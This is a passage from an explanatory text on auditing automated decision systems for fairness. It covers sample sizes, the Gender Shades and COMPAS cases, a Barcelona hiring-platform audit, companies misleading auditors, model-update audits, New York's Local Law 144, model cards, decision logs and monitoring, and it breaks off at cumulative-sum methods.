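If the smaller group makes up 4% of applicants, she would have to draw about 9,600 applications at random to find 385 of its members. That sample would also contain more than 9,000 people from the larger group, so she would know the larger group's rate very precisely. Because of that precision, she would need only about 200 people from the smaller group, or roughly 5,000 applications in all. If she can choose applications by group, 770 are enough.

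Smaller differences take many more cases to detect. Telling a rate of 50% from one of 45% requires about 1,560 cases per group. Rare decisions are also hard to audit. Rates of 5% and 4% have the same ratio as 50% and 40%, but telling them apart requires about 6,700 cases per group. These sample sizes are only enough to show that the rates differ. Showing that their ratio is below 0.8 takes more cases the closer the true ratio is to 0.8.

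### Gender Shades and its follow-up

The *Gender Shades* audit of 2018 used test queries. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled them by sex and skin type. They submitted the photographs to products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that classify faces as male or female. The products had error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and up to 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru published the results and named the companies.

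In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested whether this had changed anything. They ran the same photographs through newer versions of the three companies' products, and through products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered. The three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. For the same group, Amazon's error rate was 31.4% and Kairos's was 22.5%.

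If the improvement had come only from general progress in the field, Amazon and Kairos should have done about as well as the named companies. But two companies make a small comparison group, and nobody had measured earlier versions of their products. The named companies also knew what kind of photographs the auditors used, so their products may have improved more on this test than elsewhere.

### The COMPAS dispute

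US courts use a commercial tool called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked whether they were charged with new crimes over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. The developer replied that the tool was calibrated, meaning that a given score indicated about the same risk for Black and white defendants (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*).

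An invented example with 1,000 people in each group shows how both could be right.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, reoffended | 390 | 260 |
| High risk, did not reoffend | 210 | 140 |
| Low risk, reoffended | 120 | 180 |
| Low risk, did not reoffend | 280 | 420 |

In both groups, 65% of the people with a high score reoffended (390 of 600 in group 1 and 260 of 400 in group 2), as did 30% of those with a low score, so a judge can interpret a score the same way for everyone. But people in group 1 who did not reoffend have good reason to complain, because the tool gave 43% of them a high score (210 of 490), compared with only 25% of the people in group 2 who did not reoffend (140 of 560).

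The false positive rates differ because 51% of group 1 reoffended, compared with 44% of group 2. The developer could equalise the rates by giving low scores to 250 of the 600 high-risk people in group 1, chosen at random, which would reduce that group's rate to 25%. But a low score would then mean a 43% chance of reoffending in group 1 and a 30% chance in group 2, so the tool would no longer be calibrated.

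Vadlamani and colleagues note that an auditing program called AVOIR confirmed both sides' claims. More data would not have settled the dispute, because the parties disagreed about the standard. A court most concerned about wrongly detaining people has reason to prefer ProPublica's measure, while one deciding how much weight to give a score has reason to prefer the developer's. The records that both sides used are also a problem, because they show who was charged with a crime, not who committed one.

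### An audit of a whole hiring process

ProPublica had scores and later outcomes, but many decisions involve several steps and several people. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) is an audit of the recruitment service of Barcelona Activa, Barcelona's economic development agency. Employers send the agency vacancies, and its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The audit, published in August 2026, covers about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

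Galdón-Clavell divided the process into seven stages and asked what the agency could see at each one.

| Stage | What happens | What the agency can't see |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Vacancy | An employer sends a job description and requirements | Whether the requirements discriminate, as there is no set procedure for reviewing them |
| 2. Assignment | One analyst takes on the vacancy | How analysts' decisions compare |
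| 3. Keywords | The analyst turns the requirements into filters and search terms | Which terms the analyst chose |
| 4. Search | TalentClue matches and ranks candidates | The matching logic, and which filters the analyst used |
| 5. Results | TalentClue returns some profiles | Who was left out |
| 6. Shortlist | The analyst reviews the profiles and picks candidates | The reasons for each choice |
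| 7. Employer | The employer interviews candidates and decides | Most of what happens after the shortlist |

Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares imply that women's hiring rate was about 0.93 of men's, which is above 0.8. The results were different when shortlists were broken down by kind of job.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
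|---|---|---|---|
| Salary of €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |

For jobs paying under €15,000, the ratio was 1.01. An overall figure can hide gaps like these if men and women are considered for different jobs. Suppose 80% of men's entries and 50% of women's were for full-time jobs, and the shortlisting rates were those in the table. The overall ratio would be 0.89, although women did much worse than men in full-time jobs.

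In property and architecture, women were 27.0% of the candidates that the search matched to vacancies but only 14.6% of those shortlisted, so analysts shortlisted them at less than half the rate of men. In 15 of 20 sectors, the search matched women's profiles to vacancies with lower minimum salaries than men's, and the difference was statistically significant in 12 of those 15. Among candidates aged 46 to 55, analysts shortlisted 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men.

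Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the data, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. Galdón-Clavell found this by comparing the candidates with official labour statistics. No ratio calculated from the data could have revealed it, because there was nobody in this age group to count. Perhaps older people never registered, analysts or employers screened them out, or somebody removed them when preparing the data.

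The audit does not show which stage caused the gaps. TalentClue lets analysts filter by sex and age, but nobody recorded whether they did. The vendor did not tell the agency or the auditor how the platform matched and ranked candidates, or share the results of any fairness tests it had run. The data also contained no qualifications or work experience, so some gaps may reflect differences between candidates. Galdón-Clavell therefore presents the results only as evidence of unequal outcomes.

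Significance tests of this kind usually treat entries as independent, but the same candidate can appear in many entries, so the results are less certain than the p-values suggest. Only about 10 of the 285 non-binary entries led to a shortlisting (3.51%, against 11.89% for men), and the audit describes this result as indicative. It also reports that there were 242 candidates from outside the EU and that the agency forwarded 0.077% of them to employers. That would be about a fifth of one person, so the two figures can't refer to the same group. The parity in hiring is also doubtful, because the agency does not systematically collect data on what happens after shortlisting.

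Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the kind New York requires would have found the system non-discriminatory. That is true if the auditor looked only at hires, but New York's rule counts the people a tool moves forward, and the closest equivalent here is the shortlist. In 2017, about 18% of candidates were shortlisted, and the rates for men and women differed by 6.5 percentage points. If the groups were about equal in size, the lower rate was about 0.7 times the higher one, below the four-fifths threshold.

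By 2022 the gap had shrunk to less than 1.3 points. The overall shortlisting rate had also halved, to about 9%, which alone would have cut the gap to just over 3 points. The rest of the reduction must have another cause, such as a change in who applied or in how analysts chose. An audit of either year alone would have given a misleading account of the other.

### Companies that answer auditors differently

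The agency cooperated with its auditor and supplied past decisions. A less willing company could use one model for its customers and another for the auditor. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulators currently have to notify companies before an audit, which gives the companies time to prepare. The paper cites two research projects with Meta. In one, scientists found discrepancies in the data the company supplied, and in the other, they found that Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently before and during the study. These findings alone don't prove that anyone meant to deceive.

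A company can most easily deceive an auditor who measures only selection rates. To fake equal rates on the 1,000 cashier applications, the company could report that the tool had also selected 80 of group B's low scorers. Both groups would then appear to have a selection rate of 50%, but real applicants would still get the same decisions as before.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the auditor keep a private set of cases with known right answers, because false answers will usually be less accurate than honest ones. In the cashier example, the tool gets 284 of the 1,000 applicants wrong. Only about 16 of the 80 extra people would do well, so the false answers contain 332 errors. An auditor who considers an error rate above 30% suspicious would catch the company, but one who tolerates 35% would not.

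The cases must stay secret because, as the researchers prove, a company that knows what the auditor considers plausible can always find answers that look both fair and honest. The method also fails if the auditor's right answers show no gap between the groups, because the company can then make its answers fair without making them less accurate. The auditor also has to know the right answers, which is possible when the question is whether a person in a photograph is smiling, but not when it is how a rejected applicant for a cashier's job would have performed.

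In experiments, the researchers acted as the dishonest company. They took four established methods for making models fairer and applied them only to the answers the auditor would see. The models predicted employment from census data, or attributes such as smiling from photographs of celebrities. The company could typically hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points. The researchers then set a limit on errors, based on the most accurate model they could train, and gave the auditor between 100 and 5,000 cases. For smiling, the gap the company could hide shrank to nearly nothing as the number of cases grew. In the other three experiments the company could still hide part of the gap, because the tasks were harder and even unaltered models made enough errors for altered answers to pass as ordinary mistakes.

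These experiments assume that the company receives all the test cases at once and knows they come from an auditor. An auditor who submits them one at a time through the public website, as an ordinary applicant would, is much harder to fool. She could also collect decisions from real applicants and compare them with what the company told her. The cryptographic proofs described earlier show that a particular model made a decision, but Garcia Bourrée and colleagues consider them intrusive and technically restrictive. Companies have not yet adopted them.

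### Models that change after the audit

A company can also answer an audit honestly and then replace the model. A regulator could forbid any change to the answers on the audit cases, but *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) explains why this may be too strict. In an earlier method by Yan and Zhang, someone could almost reconstruct the model from its answers on the audit cases, so a company that has to keep those answers can hardly change its model at all.

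Ajarra and Basu instead have the company tell the auditor what kind of model it might switch to. The auditor uses the audited decisions to look for models of that kind with the same gap in selection rates. She has to find one such model in what they call weak auditing, and all of them in strong auditing.

For example, one version of the cashier tool selects everyone with at least two years' experience. If experience is again spread evenly from 0 to 4 years in group A and from 0 to 3.2 years in group B, the selection rates are 50% and 37.5%, a gap of 12.5 percentage points. The company says it may move the threshold but will change nothing else. Raising the threshold by a year adds 6.25 points to the gap, so any threshold between 1.84 and 2.16 years keeps the gap within one point of the audited value, and the company could choose any of these without a new audit.

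A threshold of one year would halve the gap, and a regulator would presumably want to allow that change. But it would fall outside the approved range, because the method requires the gap to stay the same, ruling out a smaller gap as well as a larger one. The method also assumes that the applicants stay the same and that the company keeps using the kind of model it declared. For very flexible kinds of model, Ajarra and Basu prove that no limited number of cases is enough to find all the acceptable models.

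An auditor can also check an update after it is made. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (Ceross and Zhu, 2026) studies audits that run the updated model and a frozen copy of the original on the same labelled cases. If the gap in true positive rates between groups was 10 points in the original and is 7 in the update, the update has narrowed it by 3. Because both models run on the same cases, an unusual sample doesn't by itself create a difference between them.

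The auditor still needs a range around the 3 points, and there are several ways to calculate one. In simulated audits, Ceross and Zhu found that the choice of method could raise or lower how often a supposed 95% range contained the true value. A method that produces narrow ranges will give more definite verdicts, but they conclude that such verdicts are not necessarily more reliable.

### Black-box and deeper access

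How much an auditor can find out depends on her access to the system. According to Vadlamani and colleagues, outside researchers, campaign groups and users generally have black-box access. Trusted third-party auditors often have grey-box access, which means some internal documents or controlled access to the system. A company's own staff can have white-box access, which means access to everything, including the weights. Regulators usually have something between grey-box and white-box access.

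An auditor with black-box access can show that the cashier tool selects too few people from group B, but not why. With the weights and training data, she could test whether the cause was the label or an input acting as a proxy, and could retrain the model to see if a change would help. She could also confirm that the model she was examining was the one in use.

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. They called for white-box access and for "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to information about how a system was developed and how people use it. The Barcelona audit supports their call for outside-the-box access. Its main results came from the agency's records of real decisions, because neither test queries to TalentClue nor its weights would have shown what analysts did with the search results.

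Companies have reasons to resist outside audits. Giving outsiders the weights risks leaking a valuable product, and even someone with only black-box access can train a copy of the model on its answers to enough queries.

#### Choosing questions as the audit goes along

Active auditing tries to learn more from fewer queries by choosing each one based on earlier answers. Suppose the auditor knows that the cashier tool selects everyone above some level of experience between 0 and 4 years, but doesn't know the threshold. She submits a form with two years' experience. If the tool selects it, she tries one year, and if not, three. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so nine forms are enough to find the threshold to within three days. She can then calculate each group's selection rate from a set of real applications, without sending the tool any more forms.

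Real models are rarely so simple. This approach also reveals the whole rule, which the company feared. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) describes a method meant to estimate the gap between groups without learning the model. The auditor asks how the model treats a person from one group compared with a person from another. From the answers, she learns where the model favours one group, perhaps among applicants with little experience, and she stops once she can estimate the overall gap. In the paper's experiments, the auditor could estimate the gap accurately while several different models were still consistent with all the answers.

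How many queries this saves depends on the model. Ajarra and Basu's limit on the number of queries grows with the number of comparisons that could each come out differently without affecting the rest. If there are many such comparisons, choosing queries carefully is not guaranteed to save any over asking about a random sample. They also give a version of the method for a company that falsifies some answers, which works only if the chance of a false answer is below one half.

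### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's rule on hiring tools implements Local Law 144, which has required annual audits since July 2023 for tools that choose candidates for jobs or promotions. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Each violation can cost up to $1,500 per day.

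The law applies only if a tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer whose managers consider the score alongside other things can decide that the law doesn't apply. Barcelona Activa's system might well have been outside the law, because its analysts made the final choice of candidates.

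Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that the rules also don't settle how an auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence she should collect or how she should interpret it. Where the rules are specific, they can mislead. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), who worked for an auditing company, argue in *Local Law 144* that the scoring rate, which is the share of a group that scores above the median, misses differences elsewhere in the distribution. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but the 20 highest scores all belong to men. The ratio of the women's scoring rate to the men's is 1.0, but an employer who interviews only the top 20 will see no women.

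Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of 19 in the law's first six months, and Wright and colleagues (2024) found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers, or about 5%. More than 18 may have complied, because an employer that doesn't use such a tool, or has concluded that its tool falls outside the definition, has no duty to post anything. An outsider can't tell these employers from ones that are breaking the law. PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring* therefore goes too far in describing the 18 as the number that had complied.

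Galdón-Clavell reports that 96% of the published audits in the same study showed ratios above 0.8. (No whole number of 18 reports comes to 96%, so the figure may count individual ratios.) The published audits may come mainly from employers with good results, because an employer with a bad result can stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't cover it. The high percentage therefore may not mean that most hiring tools are fair by this measure. Gerchick and colleagues later examined 116 public audits and called them "incomplete evaluations of algorithmic bias".

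The law relies on the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection to find violations. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper reports that when the Comptroller's staff made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, but the Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department acknowledged its technical expertise was limited, yet the department had not consulted the city's technology office when judging possible violations.

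The department received very few complaints, and the Comptroller criticised it for not finding out why. Misrouted calls are part of the reason, but a rejected applicant also can't tell from her own case that a selection rate is skewed. Enforcing the law therefore requires someone to examine employers nobody has complained about, and the Comptroller recommended that the department do more of this. The department accepted most of the recommendations and agreed, where appropriate, to interview employers and ask them to demonstrate their tools.

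The department now has more capacity to do so. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and that Sam Levine, its commissioner since early 2026, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them. New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

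Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but requires employers to notify applicants and employees about automated tools rather than commission audits. The Washington Legal Foundation notes that courts hearing discrimination claims may consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias. Employers that expect to be sued will therefore have a reason to audit, though they will have no duty to publish the results.

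## Documentation of data, models and decisions

Galdón-Clavell could not tell which stage of Barcelona's hiring process caused the gaps between men and women, partly because nobody had recorded which filters the analysts used. Someone has to record such details at the time, because an auditor can't reconstruct them years later. The same is true of where a data set came from and how a developer tested a model.

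### Documents about the system

A datasheet describes a data set by answering a set of questions about it. Timnit Gebru and her colleagues proposed that whoever compiles the data should explain why and how they collected them, how they labelled them, what is missing and which uses they advise against. In the case of the lender's records for South, a datasheet from the other company would have mentioned the high interest and short deadlines, and the lender could have seen that a repayment rate of 70% was a poor guide to ordinary loans.

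A model card lists a trained model's intended use, test conditions, results (ideally for each group separately) and known limitations. Researchers at Google introduced the format in 2019, mainly to keep people from using a model on cases its developer had never considered. A card for Epic's first sepsis model could have disclosed that Epic counted a stay as sepsis if the hospital billed for sepsis. Hospitals would then have known, before relying on the accuracy figure, that it was for a different outcome from the one they cared about.

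The European Union's AI Act requires a longer document, the technical file, for "high-risk" systems, which include hiring tools. The European Commission's *Article 11* requires the provider to write the file before release and keep it up to date. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form. The file is for the authorities and for notified bodies, organisations that assess whether products comply with EU law. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*, the provider must keep the file available to the authorities for 10 years, and the requirements take effect on 2 December 2027 for the category that includes hiring tools.

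The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists what a provider's documentation must contain. It must describe the system's purpose and version, what the system optimises for, and the reasons for the main design choices. It must include datasheets on where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned them, along with test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also give the system's accuracy for the groups it is meant for, explain why the performance measures are appropriate, and describe changes to the system and the plan for monitoring it.

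If such a rule had covered the health tool, its maker would have had to state that the tool optimised for total medical cost and explain why accuracy at predicting cost was the right measure for allocating nurses. An official who read that might have asked how the scores compared with how ill patients were.

### A model card for the cashier tool

Suppose the software company tests the cashier tool on 1,000 past hires whose ratings it did not use in training, and gets the same counts as in the earlier table. A short card might look like this.

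| Entry | What the company writes | Can the chain check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 2.1, March 2026 | Only with a technical check, such as a signed fingerprint |
| Intended use | Ranking applicants for cashier jobs | It can compare this with its own use |
| Uses to avoid | Other jobs, promotions | It can compare this with its own use |
| Training data | 40,000 people hired by three chains, 2018–2023 | No |
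| Label | A supervisor's rating of 4 or 5 out of 5 after a year | No, but it can judge whether the label makes sense |
| Inputs | Experience, gaps between jobs, availability; not sex or age | Partly, by sending pairs of forms that differ in one entry |
| High scores | 50% of group A, 30% of group B | Roughly, once enough people have applied |
| Good cashiers given low scores | 25% in group A, 44% in group B | No |
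| Known gaps | Few people over 55 in the training data | It can't tell whether the list is complete |

A careful reader can find problems from the documentation alone. For instance, the training data contain only people whom the chains hired, so nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done in the job.

The chain can check the 30% figure against its own applicants. If 250 people from group B apply and the tool gives 60 of them a high score, the rate is 24%. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in ten. If the rate were still 24% after 1,000 applicants, chance would be an unlikely explanation, because it would produce such a difference only about one time in 50. Even then, the company may have reported its test result accurately, because the chain's applicants may differ from the people in the test.

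The share of good cashiers who get low scores is probably the most important figure for applicants, but the chain has to accept it unchecked unless it hires some low scorers at random and waits a year for their ratings.

### How complete published documentation is

Many developers publish their model cards on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) covers the 500 most downloaded models there that classify text as positive, negative or neutral. Four people compared each card with the site's 39-entry template. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automatic tool on 97,940 models of many kinds, each with more than 100 downloads. The table shows how many models lacked information on each subject.

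| Subject | Kadasi and colleagues, 500 models | Erfan and colleagues, 97,940 models |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 68% | 61% (59,398) |
| Training settings | 59% | 75% (73,056) |
| Limitations | 96% (with bias and risks) | 83% (81,547) |
| Safety risks | Counted under limitations | 90% (88,385) |
| Intended use | 85% | 100% (97,940) |
| Uses to avoid | 99% | Not counted |

The 100% for intended use is probably a fault in the tool. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 popular cards and found that 12 covered intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the tool extracts text may affect which entries it finds, so their other figures may also overstate how much is missing. But the tool also counts an entry as present whatever it contains, which understates how much is missing. Nearly every model had a description, but only 211 descriptions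 were more than placeholder text. Similarly, naming a data set answers very few of the questions in a datasheet.

The typical user probably sees a better card than the table's figures from Kadasi and colleagues suggest. They note that the 100 most downloaded models of this type account for more than 99.99% of downloads, so at least 400 of their 500 cards belong to models that hardly anyone downloads. More popular models also tended to have more complete cards (a rank correlation of 0.62).

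Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at the 500 most downloaded models of any kind in January 2026. Of these, 498 had a card and 376 had entries on safety, but only 183 used any of the researchers' keywords for harmful bias. Among these models, popularity was unrelated to how much the developer had written about safety and governance. That doesn't necessarily contradict Kadasi and colleagues, since all 500 models were popular and a keyword count doesn't measure completeness. The developer mattered more than popularity, with cards from Meta and Google using many of the keywords and cards for Alibaba's Qwen models using few.

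Chae and colleagues also found that developers often rely on general disclaimers, such as "may generate harmful content", without describing any test or observed failure. These disclaimers still add to a keyword count.

Developers seem to write most about what other developers need to run a model. Of the 18 popular model cards in *Learning From the Best*, 17 included sample code. Over 90% of the 100 cards in *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) described the model's architecture, its computing requirements and the measures used to evaluate it. About 60% listed uses to avoid, and about 20% discussed how to interpret the model.

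### Whether documentation changes what people do

The link between complete cards and downloads could mean that users prefer well-documented models, or that developers spend more time on the cards of models that are already popular. Kadasi and colleagues found only a weak link between complete cards and performance (correlations of 0.23 or less), so users who choose models with complete cards gain little in accuracy. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites research in which interactive cards helped people understand how a model behaves, but this understanding may not change which models they choose or how they use them.

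Writing a card could also make developers notice problems. Raman and colleagues argue that a company that has to disclose the make-up of its data must confront biases it might otherwise overlook. But the changes in company behaviour they cite mostly followed published audits, and they warn that disclosure is "no guarantee of accountability". *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes an interview study in which developers were selective about which ethical issues they documented. None of these works compares developers who had to write a card with similar developers who did not, so they don't show how large any effect is.

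### Decision logs

A model card summarises how a tool performed in tests, while a decision log records what happened in each real case. An auditor of the cashier tool would need at least the following for every applicant, including those the tool rejected.

| Record | Example | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The form as the tool received it | Run the case again, look for proxies |
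| Model version | Version 2.1 and the threshold for an interview | Find the rule that applied |
| Output | A low score | Calculate the tool's selection rates |
| Human action | The manager interviewed her anyway, with the reason and date | Separate the manager's effect from the tool's |
| Outcome | Hired, rated 4 out of 5 a year later | Calculate error rates |

She also needs each applicant's group, which the chain can store separately so that managers don't see it.

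If the log doesn't record what managers did with each recommendation, an auditor can't tell whether the tool or the managers caused a gap between groups. Suppose the tool recommends 300 of 600 applicants from group A and 120 of 400 from group B. Managers interview 285 and 90 of them, and nobody else. The interview rates are 47.5% for group A and 22.5% for group B, a ratio of 0.47. The auditor can see from the log that the tool recommended 50% of group A and 30% of group B, a ratio of 0.60, and that managers accepted 95% of its recommendations in group A and 75% in group B, a ratio of 0.79. The two ratios multiply to 0.47, so replacing the tool would fix only part of the problem.

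*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) makes a similar case for recording what people do. It argues that many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what, and that a log of inputs, outputs and model versions can't show this. It proposes also recording when authority passes between people and the system, when someone exercises oversight, how they correct mistakes and who is responsible for the final decision.

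The law is less specific. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor the system. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the result. For a hiring tool, the provider has to work out which events are relevant.

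Companies can also delete logs too soon. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same minimum for providers. A cashier's rating arrives after a year, so a chain that kept logs only for the minimum would delete the score before anyone could compare it with the rating. Six months may also be too short for an audit of selection rates. If 40 people from group B apply each month, the log will hold 240 of them, but the auditor needs about 385 from each group to reliably tell a rate of 50% from one of 40%. The chain could argue that a longer period is appropriate, although data protection law may limit how long it can keep the forms.

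Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, studied 85 software projects whose developers had shown some interest in responsible AI. The projects made 5,733 calls to code libraries for that purpose, of which 5,120 were for privacy and 118 for fairness. Developers did not usually log fairness measures. An auditor can still calculate a selection rate later if the log has every decision and every applicant's group, but she can't recover an applicant's form if nobody kept it.

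### What Amsterdam wrote about Smart Check

Amsterdam described its welfare model in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a public website where government bodies explain the algorithms they use. In the register's automatic English translation, the city wrote that the model "treats different groups more equally than it does now", and that this held for "almost all" the sensitive characteristics it had analysed, including nationality and age. It also said that the model was better than staff at judging which applications deserved investigation, so fewer people would be investigated needlessly.

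In the pilot, the model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, was hardly more accurate, and was biased against women and Dutch nationals. The claim about equal treatment could still be true in a narrow sense, because the caseworkers' errors had affected the same groups. But someone who relied on the entry would not have expected these results.

The city last changed the entry on 10 September 2025, almost two years after it ended the pilot. The status is "out of use" and the end date is September 2023, but the entry doesn't include the reason the city stopped using the model. In the text, the city still promises to decide after the pilot whether the new method is better for residents.

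The claim about equal treatment was hard to check even before the pilot. The city gave no figures, did not name its measure of fairness and did not identify the exceptions to "almost all". The choice of measure mattered, because reweighting the training data had made the model fairer by one measure and less fair by another. Reporters could check the claim only because the city, according to the Pulitzer Center, answered a public records request by releasing several versions of the model and data on how it had assessed real applicants.

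### False documents and outdated ones

Amsterdam's entry looks mostly outdated rather than false when it was written, since the city had tested the model and based its claims on the results. Some doubt remains because the city could not fully reproduce those results later.

If a model's results in use differ from those on its card, the company can look for the cause by running the old version on the old test cases. Suppose the cashier tool's card gives a rate of 30% for group B and the chain now finds 24%. If the old version, 2.1, does not give 30% of group B's past hires a high score, the card was probably false. If it does, the company can run the same version on the chain's recent applications. A result of 24% would mean that the applicants differ from the past hires, and a result of 30% would point to a later update of the model. The company can run these tests only if it has kept the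 old version and the test cases.

A true figure can also mislead if it comes from an easier test. Kadasi and colleagues report that about 88% of the models whose cards gave a score did worse when the researchers tested them, and conclude that the developers had overstated performance. But few cards named the test data, so the researchers had to use other data sets from similar fields. Models often do worse on unfamiliar text, so a model could be among the 88% even if its developer reported the score honestly. The cards' clearest fault is that readers can't tell from them whether a score was honest or overstated.

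A signature and the threat of a penalty discourage a provider from writing something false in its documentation, but they don't keep the documentation up to date. The provider also needs a rule about when to revise it, such as after every new version of the system. The provider should keep the earlier text too, because otherwise nobody can later establish what it claimed at the time.

Documentation is also more useful when it dates its results. Amsterdam wrote that its model "treats" groups more equally, a claim that can stop being true without anyone editing it. If the city had reported the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged among applications from April 2021 to March 2022, the pilot could not have made the statement outdated, and readers would have known how old the evidence was.

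### The case for documentation

Much of a card takes little work to write, because the provider already knows which label it chose, where the data came from and what its tests showed. Obermeyer and colleagues needed the linked medical records of almost 50,000 patients to measure the health tool's bias. A line on a card stating that the label was total cost would have given hospitals a reason to look for the bias, though it would not have shown how large the bias was. Researchers are also trying to reduce the work by having language models draft cards. A language model can summarise a developer's notes, but it can't supply results for a group that nobody tested.

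The other checks also need records to compare against. An auditor who finds a shop using the cashier tool to choose warehouse staff can call that misuse only if the company has written down what the tool is for. A chain that sees a selection rate of 24% needs a record of the earlier 30% rate to know that it has changed.

A provider can defeat this purpose by writing only statements that no result could contradict, such as a warning that the model may be biased. Chae and colleagues doubt that demand from users will solve the problem, since in their sample popular models are no better documented than others. They want minimum disclosure requirements that apply regardless of a model's popularity or developer. Their proposed safety card would cover the earlier models and synthetic data that shaped a model, its safety training, and its safety test results.

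## Continuous monitoring

The chain makes a single check when it compares group B's selection rate in its shops, 24%, with the 30% on the model card. A monitor repeats such checks while the tool is in use. At Barcelona Activa, a monitor could have shown that the gap between men and women changed from year to year, which an audit of one year would have missed.

A monitor is a loop of five steps. The chain could go through them every week.

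| Step | What the chain does | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Log cases | Records each form, score, tool version and decision, with applicants' groups in a separate file | Some shops stop sending records |
| Compute measures | Calculates each group's selection rate for the past week | One group has too few applicants |
| Compare with a limit | Raises an alarm if the gap passes a level set in advance | Staff get so many false alarms that they ignore them |
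| Investigate | Checks the records, then looks for a new version of the tool or a change in who applies | Nobody has the job of doing this |
| Correct or withdraw | Changes the threshold, goes back to an earlier version or stops using the tool | The manager who could stop the tool depends on it |

The investigation should start with the records, because a missing batch of applications can look just like a change in the tool.

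Fairness corrections also need monitoring, because they can make matters worse. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) tested a common correction that sets a separate score threshold for each group. It narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of 14 combinations of model and data set where the gap started above 20 percentage points. It widened the gap in 3 of 4 combinations where the gap started below 5 points. In the five large-gap cases where it had failed, the correction narrowed the gap when Narla either left out very small groups or chose the thresholds on separate data. Some of the apparent harm may therefore have come from how Narla first measured the gaps or set the thresholds.

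### Why repeating an ordinary test fails

Suppose 100 people from each group apply every week, and in the long run the tool selects half of each group. The weekly rates will still differ by chance. An ordinary test at the 5% level raises an alarm when the gap is above about 14 percentage points, which happens by chance in one week out of 20. Over 52 independent weeks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%, and the average number of false alarms is 2.6.

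The test is also poor at finding real problems. If the tool favoured group A by 6 points, the alarm would go off in only about one week in seven. Staff who had already looked into two or three false alarms might not investigate the next one.

The chain could test each week at the stricter 0.1% level (5% divided by 52), which would keep the chance of any false alarm in the year to about 5%. But it would then need about 840 applicants from each group, instead of 385, to tell a rate of 50% from one of 40% in a single week with 80% power. It would also have to allow another 5% chance of a false alarm the following year.

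Testing all the data since release, instead of only the latest week's, makes false alarms less frequent but doesn't prevent them. After 50 tests of the accumulated data, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 32%, and it approaches 100% if testing continues indefinitely.

### Cumulative sums

A small gap that lasts for months matters more than a large one that lasts a week. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is a method from factory quality control that adds up small excesses over time:

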